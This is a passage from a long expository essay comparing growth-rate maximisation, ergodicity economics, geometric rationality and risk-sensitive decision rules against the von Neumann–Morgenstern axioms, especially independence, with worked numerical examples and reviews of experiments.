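If everyone instead receives a public forecast that is right no more than 75% of the time, growth rises by exactly the mutual information between the forecast and the weather. A forecast that is right 70% of the time adds 0.082 to the growth rate. Above 75%, the mutual information is only an upper limit on the increase. A perfect forecast has mutual information of 0.693 but adds only 0.405, because growth cannot exceed log 3.

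Individual risk corresponds instead to wishful thinking. A wishful thinker chooses what to believe as well as what to do, and incurs a penalty for beliefs that differ from the true probabilities. If each follower of R faces its own weather, the corresponding wishful thinker believes that the chance of rain is 75%. It makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser, so an observer can't distinguish the two from their choices alone.

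### When do diminishing returns make a growth investor cautious?

An expected-utility maximiser becomes more risk-averse if we apply an increasing, concave function to its utility. In *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, Whitmeyer (2026) instead applies a function f to the gross return r of every asset. An investor who maximises expected log return then divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. Whitmeyer proves that f never lowers the safe share, whatever the returns, if and only if f is strictly increasing and concave and r/f(r) is convex.

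Concavity alone isn't enough. Let the safe asset return 1 and the risky asset return 0.5 or 4 with equal probability. The investor puts five sixths of their wealth in the risky asset. If we replace every return with its square root, which is a concave transformation, the risky asset returns 0.71 or 2 and the investor puts everything in it.

For an investor who already holds only the risky asset, the marginal benefit of holding more of it is 1 − 1/y, where y is its return relative to the safe asset. Taking square roots reduces the benefit in the good case from 0.75 to 0.5, but it reduces the loss in the bad case from 1 to 0.41. The loss shrinks by more than the benefit, which favours the risky asset. Requiring r/f(r) to be convex rules this out. For example, f(r) = r/(1 + r) satisfies both conditions, and it lowers the risky share from five sixths to two thirds.

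Robson's function ψ, which converts food into offspring, plays the same role as f. Suppose a safe behaviour gives each member who follows it 1 unit of food, while a risky one gives all who follow it either 0.5 or 4, with equal probability. If offspring are proportional to food, the population grows fastest when five sixths of its members take the risk. If offspring are proportional to the square root of food, it grows fastest when every member does. In this example, diminishing returns to food increase the share of members that should take a shared risk, even though they make individual risks less attractive.

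Whitmeyer also applies the theorem to rationally inattentive agents. Making such an agent's utility function more concave doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the safe action more often. The new function has to be sufficiently more concave, because rescaling utility also changes the relative cost of information. An outside option that the agent can take after seeing its payoff never makes the agent less willing to take the risky action.

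### If the weather changes more quickly

The advantage of mixing R and S depends on how long each kind of weather lasts. Suppose the weather changes ten times as often, and each behaviour's log growth per period is a tenth of what it was. Over one original period, the half-and-half population's log growth is 0.564, barely more than the 0.549 for R or S alone. Steiner and colleagues show that, when one behaviour has a higher average growth rate than the others, hedging stops being worthwhile once periods are short enough. In this example, everyone should follow improved R.

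Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, take this to its limit with a model in which births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that change with the environment. The behaviour that grows fastest then maximises expected utility, with the same attitude to individual and shared risk. If R makes a population grow at a rate of log 3 in rain and zero in sun, the population's long-run rate is 0.549. The rate is the same if a newly chosen half of the population follows R at every moment while the rest follow S.

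Robson and Samuelson explain why this doesn't contradict the earlier model. When half the population follows R throughout a rainy year, that half triples while the other half stays the same size, so the total doubles. When members keep switching between the two halves, the total grows only by a factor of √3. One model averages growth factors over a whole period, and the other averages growth rates at each moment. Which model is appropriate depends on how long good or bad luck stays with the same individuals and their descendants.

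Sudden disasters are an exception even in continuous time. If a flood has a 10% chance of killing 90% of a population, it reduces log population size by 0.230 on average. If each member instead faces a separate 9% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is the same, but log population size falls by only 0.094. Robatto and Szentes find that the disaster term in their formula isn't expected utility, and that it makes shared risks worse than individual ones.

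A delay between birth and first reproduction also makes the two kinds of risk differ again. In Robson and Samuelson's model, rare shared changes in fertility make the population grow faster than constant fertility at the average rate would if they affect the young, and slower if they affect the old. Evolution might therefore favour people who seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them later in life.

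### Geometric rationality

Robson's formula amounts to a geometric mean, across states, of the average number of offspring in each state. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) proposes a standard of rational choice with the same structure. An agent has several utility functions, each with a weight. It calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function, takes the weighted geometric mean of the results, and prefers the lottery with the higher mean. With only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. R and S fit the definition with two functions, one counting offspring in rain and the other counting them in sun.

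Garrabrant uses the name more broadly for techniques that maximise a geometric mean of some quantity, including Kelly betting. Kelly betting needs only one utility function, so it satisfies the axioms. But an agent with several utility functions can violate independence, an axiom Garrabrant openly rejects.

In Garrabrant's main example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston. Bob then learns that he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California best, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already gains so much from the chance of California. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit the story.

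| Option | Bob | Alice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.387 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.548 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.534 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.520 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but mixing each with the same 80% chance of California reverses that preference. If the California offer falls through, they must stick with Atlanta, even though they would have chosen Boston had California never come up. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own competing desires the same way.

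Critics have replied with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If the group's ranking and each member's ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With the numbers above, any weighted sum that favours Boston over Atlanta also favours Boston as the fallback from California. But the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, so it can't show that Alice and Bob are wrong to violate independence.

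Some critics conclude that the geometric mean is a good procedure for reaching agreement but that calling the result a preference is misleading. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. *unpacking geometric rationality* interprets Garrabrant's rule in this way, with zero as the value of no agreement. Each party to such a bargain can satisfy independence even though the agreement doesn't. Garrabrant asks in return why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't.

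A geometric mean depends on where zero is, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no meaningful zero. If we add 0.5 to all of Alice's utilities, her own choices stay the same, but the couple now prefers Boston as the fallback too, and the violation disappears. In the bargaining interpretation, the zero is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. When the rule is applied to a single person, it is much less clear what would set the zero for each of their competing desires.

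Another objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agrees that the couple should maximise a sum if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, and says he chose a major life decision as his example because compensation would be difficult.

Critics also propose restoring independence by recording in each outcome whether the job offer came. Atlanta after a failed offer could then have a higher utility than Boston after a failed offer, even though Boston is better when there was never a job. This accounts for the original story, but not for how the couple's choice depends on the probability of the offer. With the numbers above, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback when the chance of an offer is above about 31%, and Boston when it is below. An expected-utility maximiser who records only whether the offer came would choose the same fallback at every probability.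 To match the couple's choices, the outcome would have to include the probability itself, as in "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California".

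## Should the ranking of a gamble depend on its duration and on how wealth grows?

So far, growth has been measured per round or per generation, with every option taking equally long. But a building project ties up money for longer than a day's trading, and an investor who keeps reinvesting cares about growth per day. A rule that divides growth by time can violate independence even if the investor holds only one option at a time.

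### Growth per day

Suppose an investor repeats a gamble, starting each round as soon as the last one ends. Let G be the rise in log wealth during a round and T the round's length in days. After n rounds, the average growth rate is

(G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)/(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns each into a sample average. By the law of large numbers, the rate converges to E[G]/E[T], the expected log gain divided by the expected time.

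Suppose option A raises log wealth by 0.01 in 1 day, B raises it by 0.03 in 4 days, and C leaves it unchanged over 10 days. A rise of 0.01 in log wealth means that wealth grows by about 1%.

| Option, repeated for ever | Expected gain | Expected days | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.091 |
| Even chance of B or C | 1.5 | 7 | 0.214 |

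A is better than B, but mixing each with the same chance of C makes B the better choice, which violates independence. B gains 2 more than A but takes three days longer. An investor who could repeat A would gain 3 in those three days, but one who gets A or C at random would gain only about 0.27, because C takes up most of the time.

The logarithm plays no part in this reversal. The same thing would happen to a worker who maximised pounds per hour.

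### Weighted utility

We can treat each outcome x as a pair, a gain g(x) and a duration t(x). If p(x) is its probability, the growth rate is

V = Σ p(x)t(x) × [g(x)/t(x)] / Σ p(x)t(x).

The growth-per-day rule averages the outcomes' own rates, g/t, giving longer outcomes more weight. Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed rules of this form, called weighted utility, in 1979. Each outcome has a weight as well as a utility, and expected utility is the special case where all the weights are equal. If every outcome takes the same time, the growth-per-day rule therefore reduces to the expected-log rule.

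The ranking is complete and transitive because each lottery has a single rate. It is also continuous. For example, a 96.8% chance of A, with C otherwise, gains 0.75 a day and is as good as B. The rule violates independence but satisfies a weaker condition called betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. An even chance of A or B gains 0.8 a day, which is between B's 0.75 and A's 1. Betweenness also implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is just as good as either, so the rule can't justify the parent's coin toss for the one concert ticket.

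The rule is risk-neutral about duration. If B were equally likely to take 1 day or 7 days, its growth rate would still be 0.75 a day.

### A price for time

A lottery with gain G and duration T in days gains exactly r a day if E[G] − rE[T] = 0. For a fixed r, the left-hand side is linear in the probabilities, so it can serve as an expected utility. Let r* be the highest rate among the available options. Then E[G] − r*E[T] is zero for the best option and negative for any worse one. An agent can therefore find the best option by subtracting r* from the gain for each day and maximising the expected result. This is expected utility with u = g − r*t, and it satisfies all four axioms as long as r* stays the same.

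When the choice is between A and B, the price is 1, so A's net gain is 0 and B's is −1. When the choice is between their mixtures with C, the price falls to 0.214, so the mixture with B has a net gain of 0 and the mixture with A has one of about −0.68. A ranks above B when the price is above 2/3 and below B when it is under 2/3, whether or not we mix them with C, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in price.

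Whether the value of a day should change depends on what else the agent can do with its time. If it must repeat one of the two mixtures for ever, a day is worth only 0.214. But if the offer comes once, in a career that otherwise gains 0.9 a day, each day is worth 0.9 and A is better with or without C. The growth-per-day rule violates independence when it ranks permanent policies, but an agent that fits single gambles into a longer career can satisfy independence.

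Most work on growth rates avoids the problem by assuming equal durations. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) complain in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that earlier writers usually omitted the time scale from their formulas, implicitly setting it to 1. Yet Peters and Adamou also assume, for simplicity, that the delay before wealth changes is the same for every action.

### From wealth dynamics to a utility function

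Peters, Gell-Mann and Adamou are mainly interested in how gains accumulate. Their programme, ergodicity economics, is named after a property of random processes. Underwood and Paillusson (2025), in *Spectroscopic classification of non-ergodic populations*, distinguish three non-equivalent meanings of "ergodic". Peters uses the weakest, under which a quantity's average over time equals its expected value.

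A growth maximiser refuses to stake everything on the coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that, for someone with $1, this toss wins 50 cents or loses 40, and that it could instead be repeated with those same amounts each time, whatever the person's wealth. The person would then gain an average of 5 cents a round in the long run, so a growth maximiser should accept. Peters and Gell-Mann say their method offers little insight into a gamble with no future, such as a bet by someone who will die immediately after the toss.

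Peters and Adamou generalise this to other kinds of growth. They suppose that over a short time dt, wealth x changes by

dx = a(x)dt + b(x)dW,

where a(x)dt is the predictable drift and b(x)dW is a random shock. Since dW has mean zero and variance dt at every level of wealth, b(x) measures how large the shocks are when wealth is x.

They look for a function f that turns wealth into a quantity with constant drift and constant shocks. The changes in f(x) over successive periods of equal length are then independent and have the same distribution, so their average over time converges to their expected value. A small change in wealth changes f(x) by about f′(x) times as much, so the shocks to f(x) have size f′(x)b(x). Setting this to 1 gives

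f′(x) = 1/b(x),

and integrating gives f. An agent that maximises the expected change in f also maximises its long-run growth rate, so f serves as its utility function.

| Size of shocks at wealth x | Growth-maximising utility | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | x | Expected money |
| Proportional to √x | √x | Gabriel Cramer, 1728 |
| Proportional to x | log x | Bernoulli, 1738 |
| Proportional to x² | −1/x | Samuelson's Harriet |

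The drift of f(x) must be constant too. This requires a(x) = b(x)[α + b′(x)/2] for some constant α, where b′(x)/2 corrects for the curvature of f. Many ordinary wealth processes fail this condition. Peters and Adamou suggest an additive model for someone with a salary and no savings, and a multiplicative one for someone with a lot of invested capital. But if someone has both a fixed salary c and investments with shocks proportional to wealth, f must be the logarithm for its shocks to be constant. The salary then adds c/x to the drift of log wealth, and because this term shrinks as wealth grows, no function makes both the drift and the shocks constant.

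The last row of the table has a different problem. If −1/x drifts upwards with constant shocks, it reaches zero in a finite time, and wealth becomes infinite. There is then no long run over which to measure growth, so the theory explains Harriet's utility much less well than it explains Bernoulli's.

### Does a changing utility function break independence?

When the agent faces only one kind of wealth process, it maximises the expected value of a single function f, so it satisfies all four axioms. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) accordingly describes growth maximisation as expected utility maximisation with a known utility function. The dispute is about agents that face more than one kind of process.

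*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a growth maximiser violates independence because its utility function depends on how wealth grows. For example, a growth maximiser with $100 who is offered a coin toss to win $50 or lose $40 accepts if wealth grows by addition and declines if it grows by multiplication. Peters and Adamou also write that this change would be irrational under expected utility theory.

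However, an agent whose utility function never changes can make the same choices. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its final wealth, which would be W if it declined the toss. If later gains are fixed sums, it accepts when (W + 50)(W − 40) is greater than W², that is, when W is above $200. An agent with $100 now and $1,000 of wages to come therefore accepts. If an agent with $100 will instead reinvest everything, later returns multiply its wealth by the same factor whether it wins or loses. A common factor doesn't affect a logarithmic ranking, so the agent declines, as it would if the toss were its last. Its preferences over final wealth are the same in both cases, but accepting the toss leads to a different lottery over final wealth in each.

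A reader of the essay made this argument in general terms. The author replied that under additive dynamics, a growth maximiser is exactly risk-neutral, while an agent with logarithmic utility remains slightly risk-averse. This difference is real but matters mainly for large stakes. The growth maximiser would bet its last $100 on a fair coin to win $101. The same reader objected that such bets risk ruin and so are a poor way to grow.

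The author also argued that mixing A and B with a multiplicative C makes the whole process multiplicative, while an additive C makes it additive, so the choice of C can reverse the ranking of A and B. But in a probability mixture, C's dynamics affect the agent's wealth only if C comes up. The argument would make more sense for a portfolio that holds C together with A or B, like the portfolios in Lawson's axioms.

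It also has some force if the mixture repeats every round. Suppose A adds $3 a round, B adds $1, and C multiplies wealth by 1.02. Without C, A is better than B. If C replaces each of them in a random half of the rounds, wealth grows at about 1% a round in the long run with either, because a few dollars eventually make no difference to the growth rate. The strict preference for A becomes a tie, so independence fails. As with durations, this failure concerns the ranking of permanent policies, and it is not the reversal that the essay describes.

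Another reader suggested that completeness fails instead, because no single function suits both $3 a round and 2% a round. Peters and Adamou's basic criterion can compare these two. Under it, the better process is the one that is almost certain to be ahead after a long enough time. Here that is 2% a round, which eventually overtakes any fixed sum added each round. The criterion still can't rank every mixture of processes, as the opening coin toss between growth at 2% and no growth showed.

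### What economists object to

Peters and Adamou argue that expected utility is irrelevant to an individual because it is an average over possible worlds, only one of which will happen. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that nobody has to receive or experience the average. Expected utility theory represents choices between lotteries, even for one person choosing once, and requires no assumption about how wealth behaves over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports this reply, because in its proof a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, likewise says that expected utility starts from preferences over uncertainty at a point in time, whereas Peters starts from evolution over time.

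Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximising growth seems absurd. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first always divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves them with $10 million. Maximising growth still favours the first, because its average growth rate is −3 per round in logarithms to base 10, compared with −19 for the second.

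This is a good reason not to maximise growth over three rounds. But an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would make the same choice as a growth maximiser while satisfying all four axioms. The example therefore counts against the logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, but it doesn't favour expected utility over growth in general.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the theories on a standard investment problem. An investor divides their wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. An investor who maximises growth puts a share (μ − r)/σ² in the risky asset. One with a power utility function puts in (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures risk aversion and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If the risky asset has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe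 asset returns 2%, the growth maximiser borrows to hold 125% of their wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 2 holds 62.5%.

Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable implications. That seems too harsh, since in this problem the growth rule predicts one exact share while expected utility leaves γ free. Toda also grants that researchers could test the prediction. A stronger objection is that maximising the growth of wealth doesn't explain why anyone would spend it, so the rule has no evident answer to a slightly richer problem in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people want to avoid temporary drops in income and to spend more while raising children.

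### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

*On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual Allais choices as a sensible response to the whole gamble. It argues that if the common component is a large safety net, an agent can take more risk on the rest. One reader pointed out that people do the opposite, taking the safe option when the 89 tickets common to both options pay a million and the risky one when those tickets pay nothing. The safety net also doesn't help anyone who draws one of the other eleven tickets, because they don't receive the million from the 89.

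The essay also applies ergodicity economics to a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, than on black, whose chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The essay argues that growth is a concave function of the chance of winning. If so, by Jensen's inequality, a bettor's average growth over the possible urns is lower than their growth at the average chance, which would explain the preference for red.

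The essay's own formula contradicts this. For a bettor who stakes a fraction f at even odds and wins with probability p, it gives the growth rate as

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

For a fixed stake, the growth rate is linear in p, so its average over the urns equals the growth rate at the average chance. The essay also puts that average chance at 1/2, because it divides the average of 30 black balls by 60 instead of by all 90 balls.

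Suppose a winning bet gains three times the stake. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, so the best stake is 1/9 of the bettor's wealth, and log wealth grows by an average of 0.0174 a round. If the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60, the same stake on black changes log wealth by an average of −0.118 a round in the first case and 0.153 in the second. The mean of these two figures is also 0.0174, so a growth maximiser would be indifferent between red and black.

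The essay adds that a bettor who doesn't know the urn's composition can't choose the right stake, and so does worse than one who knows it. But in Ellsberg's puzzle, the bettor's alternative is to bet on red. If they draw repeatedly from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, they can learn what it contains. If there are no black balls, they stop betting on black and their long-run growth rate is 0. If there are 60, they stake 5/9 of their wealth and the rate is 0.384. The average of the two rates is 0.192, far higher than the 0.0174 from betting on red. With learning, growth maximisation therefore favours the unknown colour, whereas most people choose red.

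A bettor could still prefer red because they dislike uncertainty about their long-run growth rate. But that dislike is an attitude to risk, and ergodicity economics aims to explain choices without appealing to such attitudes.

### The Copenhagen experiments

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people's apparent utility functions change when the way wealth grows changes. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen with 18 participants (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2021). Each came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. On one day, abstract images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other, they multiplied wealth by factors from roughly a half to 2.

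Participants first learned how each of nine images affected their wealth by watching it change. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 312 choices between gambles without seeing the results. Each gamble was a pair of images, either of which was equally likely to be the outcome. At the end of the day, the computer randomly picked ten of the gambles each participant had chosen and applied the outcomes to that participant's wealth.

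Meder and colleagues found that participants' choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day. A growth-maximising model predicted the shift better than prospect theory or a fixed power utility function did.

Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated each choice in isolation. Participants received only the final total, so a proper test of expected utility would have to account for how all the choices together affect that total. They also suggest that participants were more cautious on the multiplicative day because compounding is harder to judge and people dislike unknown probabilities. The experiment also kept wealth within limits, so the two processes weren't purely additive or multiplicative.

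In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) compared the choices of people under time pressure with those of people without it. Time pressure made no difference to choices between additive gambles. With multiplicative gambles, people under time pressure were more likely to choose the option with the higher growth rate. This suggests that the tendency to maximise growth is intuitive, but if maximising growth is optimal, it is odd that people do it less when they have time to think.

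*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, 2026) reports a larger experiment designed to meet the objections. The researchers registered the design and analysis in advance and recruited 68 people. They excluded eight who had not learned the images well enough and two who did not meet the entry criteria, leaving 58 for analysis. Participants started each session with 1,000 points and made 160 choices, with 2.2 seconds for each. This time they saw the outcome after every choice, and their wealth changed at once. Their pay was proportional to their final points and averaged about $75.

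The analysis estimates η for each person in each session, where 0 means linear utility, 1 means logarithmic utility, and higher values mean more risk aversion. The growth model predicts an η of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one, while the expected utility model predicts that each person has the same η in both. The researchers planned to stop once the data were more than ten times as likely under one model as under the other (a Bayes factor above 10), and the evidence passed that threshold in favour of the growth model.

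The new design answers several of the earlier complaints. Skjold and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the sessions in how accurately people picked the better of two images. This rules out a failure to learn which images were better. But people could pick the better image without knowing how large the effects were, so they may still have found compounding harder to judge.

Skjold and colleagues still compare the growth model with a weak version of expected utility, which they call a "specific interpretation" of the theory. It again applies a fixed function to each gamble separately. Suppose instead that a participant has logarithmic utility for their final number of points. In the multiplicative session, they would treat every gamble logarithmically. In the additive session, if they expected to gain 50 points per choice, they would expect to finish with about 9,000. Losing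 400 would barely change that total, so they would treat most gambles almost linearly. Fixed logarithmic utility therefore predicts much the same shift as the growth model.

This explanation assumes that people consider the game's payout separately from the rest of their money. Someone who also counted their savings would be nearly neutral towards such small risks in both sessions. The explanation is also less convincing for the 2021 experiment, where only ten choices counted and future gains could do less to offset a loss. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people respond to how gains accumulate, but they don't show whether people maximise growth or care about the logarithm of what they take home.

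Skjold and colleagues also describe an experiment by Haghani and Dewey in which people chose how much to stake in each round of a multiplicative game. The average stake was about 15% of their wealth, not far from the 20% that maximises growth, but stakes varied widely between people and from round to round.

### An axiom for compounding

Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, builds compounding into the axioms themselves. He starts from the theory of desirable gambles, which describes an agent by the set of gambles it would accept. A standard axiom of this theory says that if an agent accepts gambles f and g, it also accepts their sum, f + g. For returns that compound, Wheeler replaces the sum with

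(1 + f)(1 + g) − 1.

A 10% return followed by a 20% return then gives 32%, not 30%.

The coin toss that gains 50% or loses 40% shows why an agent with logarithmic utility needs the new axiom. If the agent stakes half its wealth, it gains 25% or loses 20%. This leaves its expected log wealth unchanged, so it is just willing to accept. Adding this gamble to itself gives the full toss, which the agent rejects. Compounding it with itself on the same toss gives a gain of 56.25% or a loss of 36%, which the agent is again just willing to accept.

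Wheeler's axiom concerns gambles taken in succession, not probability mixtures, so it doesn't conflict with independence. The expected-log rule satisfies both.

Wheeler also claims that, under his axioms and some technical conditions, an agent accepts a gamble exactly when the gamble passes a single linear test on its log returns. If the test is an average over probabilities, this is the expected-log rule. But an agent that accepts only gambles that can't lose money also satisfies the axioms, and no single test of this kind describes its choices. Describing them takes a set of tests, much as representing an incomplete ranking takes a set of utility functions.

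One of his examples also contains an arithmetic mistake. He compares returns of 8%, −3%, 12%, 5% and −2% with steadier returns of 4%, 3%, 5%, 4% and 3%, and concludes that the steadier ones compound to more despite their lower average. But the volatile returns multiply wealth by 1.207 and the steadier ones by 1.205, so the volatile returns rank higher by compound growth as well as by average.

### Games between growth maximisers

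Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, extends the approach to games. Each player starts with some capital, and the game specifies how their payoffs accumulate. In a growth equilibrium, no player can raise their own growth rate by changing strategy alone. Abramowitz proves that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game with transformed payoffs, such as logarithms when capital grows by multiplication. The players therefore maximise expected utility, with utility functions derived from how their payoffs accumulate.

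The transformation can change how a player's opponent behaves. Suppose a firm can cheat, which multiplies its capital by 1.5 if an inspector doesn't check and by 0.6 if the inspector does, while honesty leaves its capital unchanged. The inspector prefers to check only if the firm is cheating. In equilibrium, the inspector checks often enough to make the firm indifferent between cheating and honesty. The inspector therefore checks about 56% of the time if the firm maximises expected capital and about 44% of the time if it maximises growth.

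Abramowitz's definition allows for durations, but the theorem sets them all to 1. If some outcomes took longer than others, each player would maximise a ratio of expected gain to expected time. In general, no fixed table of utilities could then replace the payoffs, because the amount to subtract from the gain for each day would depend on the player's equilibrium growth rate. An equilibrium would still exist, because betweenness ensures that any mixture of a player's best strategies is also a best strategy.

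## Which axioms do risk-sensitive rules break?

A growth maximiser's caution comes entirely from how wealth compounds. Risk-sensitive rules build caution in directly, by adjusting an average for spread, the worst outcomes or the timing of risk. The rules in the table below give every gamble a single number that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so they satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity. They differ in whether they satisfy independence, which one pair of options is enough to test.

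Suppose an agent must choose between £10 for sure and a 65% chance of £20. Now suppose there is an even chance that the agent will receive £100 instead of the option it picks. Independence requires the same choice in both situations.

| Rule | £10 for sure | 65% chance of £20 | Even chance of £10 or £100 | Even chance of the gamble or £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic (exponential utility, γ = 0.1) | 10 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 15.2 |
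| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 10 | 8.5 | −46.3 | −40.4 |
| Average of the worst half | 10 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Rank-dependent, probabilities squared | 10 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

All four rules rank the sure £10 above the gamble. Once the £100 is mixed in, only the entropic rule still does.

### Exponential utility

The entropic rule values a gamble X at

−(1/γ) log E[e^(−γX)],

where a higher γ means more caution. This is the sure amount that an agent with utility −e^(−γx) finds as good as X, so the rule is expected utility and breaks none of the axioms. As γ goes to zero, the value approaches the ordinary average, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches the worst outcome.

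Under the entropic rule, adding £1,000 to every outcome adds £1,000 to the value, so the agent's attitude to a bet doesn't depend on its wealth. Cominetti and Torrico (2013), in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, prove that the only expected-utility rules with this property are the entropic rule and the ordinary average. The entropic values of independent gambles also add up. Cominetti and Torrico show why this matters with a driver who ranks roads by average travel time plus one standard deviation. One road to a junction averages 11 minutes with a variance of 1, and another averages 10 minutes with a variance of 5. The driver takes the slower, steadier road, which scores 12.0 against 12.2. But if the trip continues along a further road with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the totals are 22.7 and 22.6, so the driver should start with the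 other road. The entropic rule never produces such a reversal, because the driver can score each road separately and add the scores.

Adding up in this way doesn't guarantee independence. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) prove that any single-number summary of a gamble that respects stochastic dominance and adds up over independent gambles must be an entropic value or a weighted average of entropic values, where the best and worst outcomes count as the extreme entropic values. An average of different entropic values isn't expected utility. For example, an agent that averages the mean with the entropic value at γ = 0.1 values the 65% gamble at 10.6, above the sure £10. With the £100 mixed in, the gamble is worth 35.8 and the sure £10 is worth 36.0, so the agent's preference reverses, which violates independence.

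### Mean minus variance

Markowitz's portfolio theory ranks investments by their mean and variance. In the simplest version, a gamble's score is E[X] − κVar(X). With κ = 1, a 1% chance of £100 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so it scores −98 and ranks below receiving nothing, which scores 0. This violates dominance, because the gamble never pays less than £0 and might pay £100.

Dominance isn't one of the four axioms, but it follows from independence for anyone who prefers more money to less. The rule ranks a sure £100 above nothing, so by independence it should also rank a 1% chance of £100, with nothing otherwise, above nothing for certain. Preferring nothing to that 1% chance therefore breaks both dominance and independence. In the table, mixing £100 with the gamble gives a higher mean and a lower variance than mixing it with the sure £10, so a smaller κ would restore independence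 only if it also changed the original choice.

The insurance theorist Karl Borch concluded in 1969 that nobody could sensibly have indifference curves between mean and variance. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his argument with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. The other pays 45 or −5 with equal chances, with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. An investor with κ = 0.025 is indifferent between them, although the second ticket is plainly better.

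David Baron replied in 1977 that mean and variance are enough for an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is quadratic, say 2ax − x² for a payoff x. Expected utility is then 2aμ − μ² − σ², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. But quadratic utility rises only until x = a and then falls. An investor with this utility who is indifferent between Borch's tickets has a = 35, and so finds a prize of 45 no better than one of 25. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that the method is coherent if no possible payoff exceeds a, a condition that rules out the large prizes an investor might care about most.

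Normally distributed payoffs are another exception. For these, the entropic value is exactly the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, so the two rules agree. However, a probability mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal, and the axioms apply to mixtures too. Baron's defence was that investors can divide their money between assets, and a risk-averse investor would always rather hold such a portfolio than toss a coin between the assets. This is a fair practical defence, but it sets aside the mixtures that the independence axiom is about, much as Aumann set aside gambles nobody will offer when he doubted that an agent must rank them.

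In 2009, Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues proposed a repair that amounts to lowering a gamble's highest payoffs whenever this improves its score. With κ = 1, a 1% chance of £100 counts as a 1% chance of about 51 pence and is worth a quarter of a penny. The repaired rule therefore ranks the gamble above getting nothing, but it gives a 1% chance of a million pounds the same value. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) identifies this insensitivity as the repair's weakness. The repaired rule also still breaks independence, because it ranks a sure million pounds above a sure £100 but is indifferent between a 1% chance of each.

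### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives the formula for gains as

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du,

where VaR_u is the payoff at the u-th quantile. Unlike a single quantile, such as the median, it takes into account how bad the bad outcomes are, and unlike mean–variance it respects dominance.

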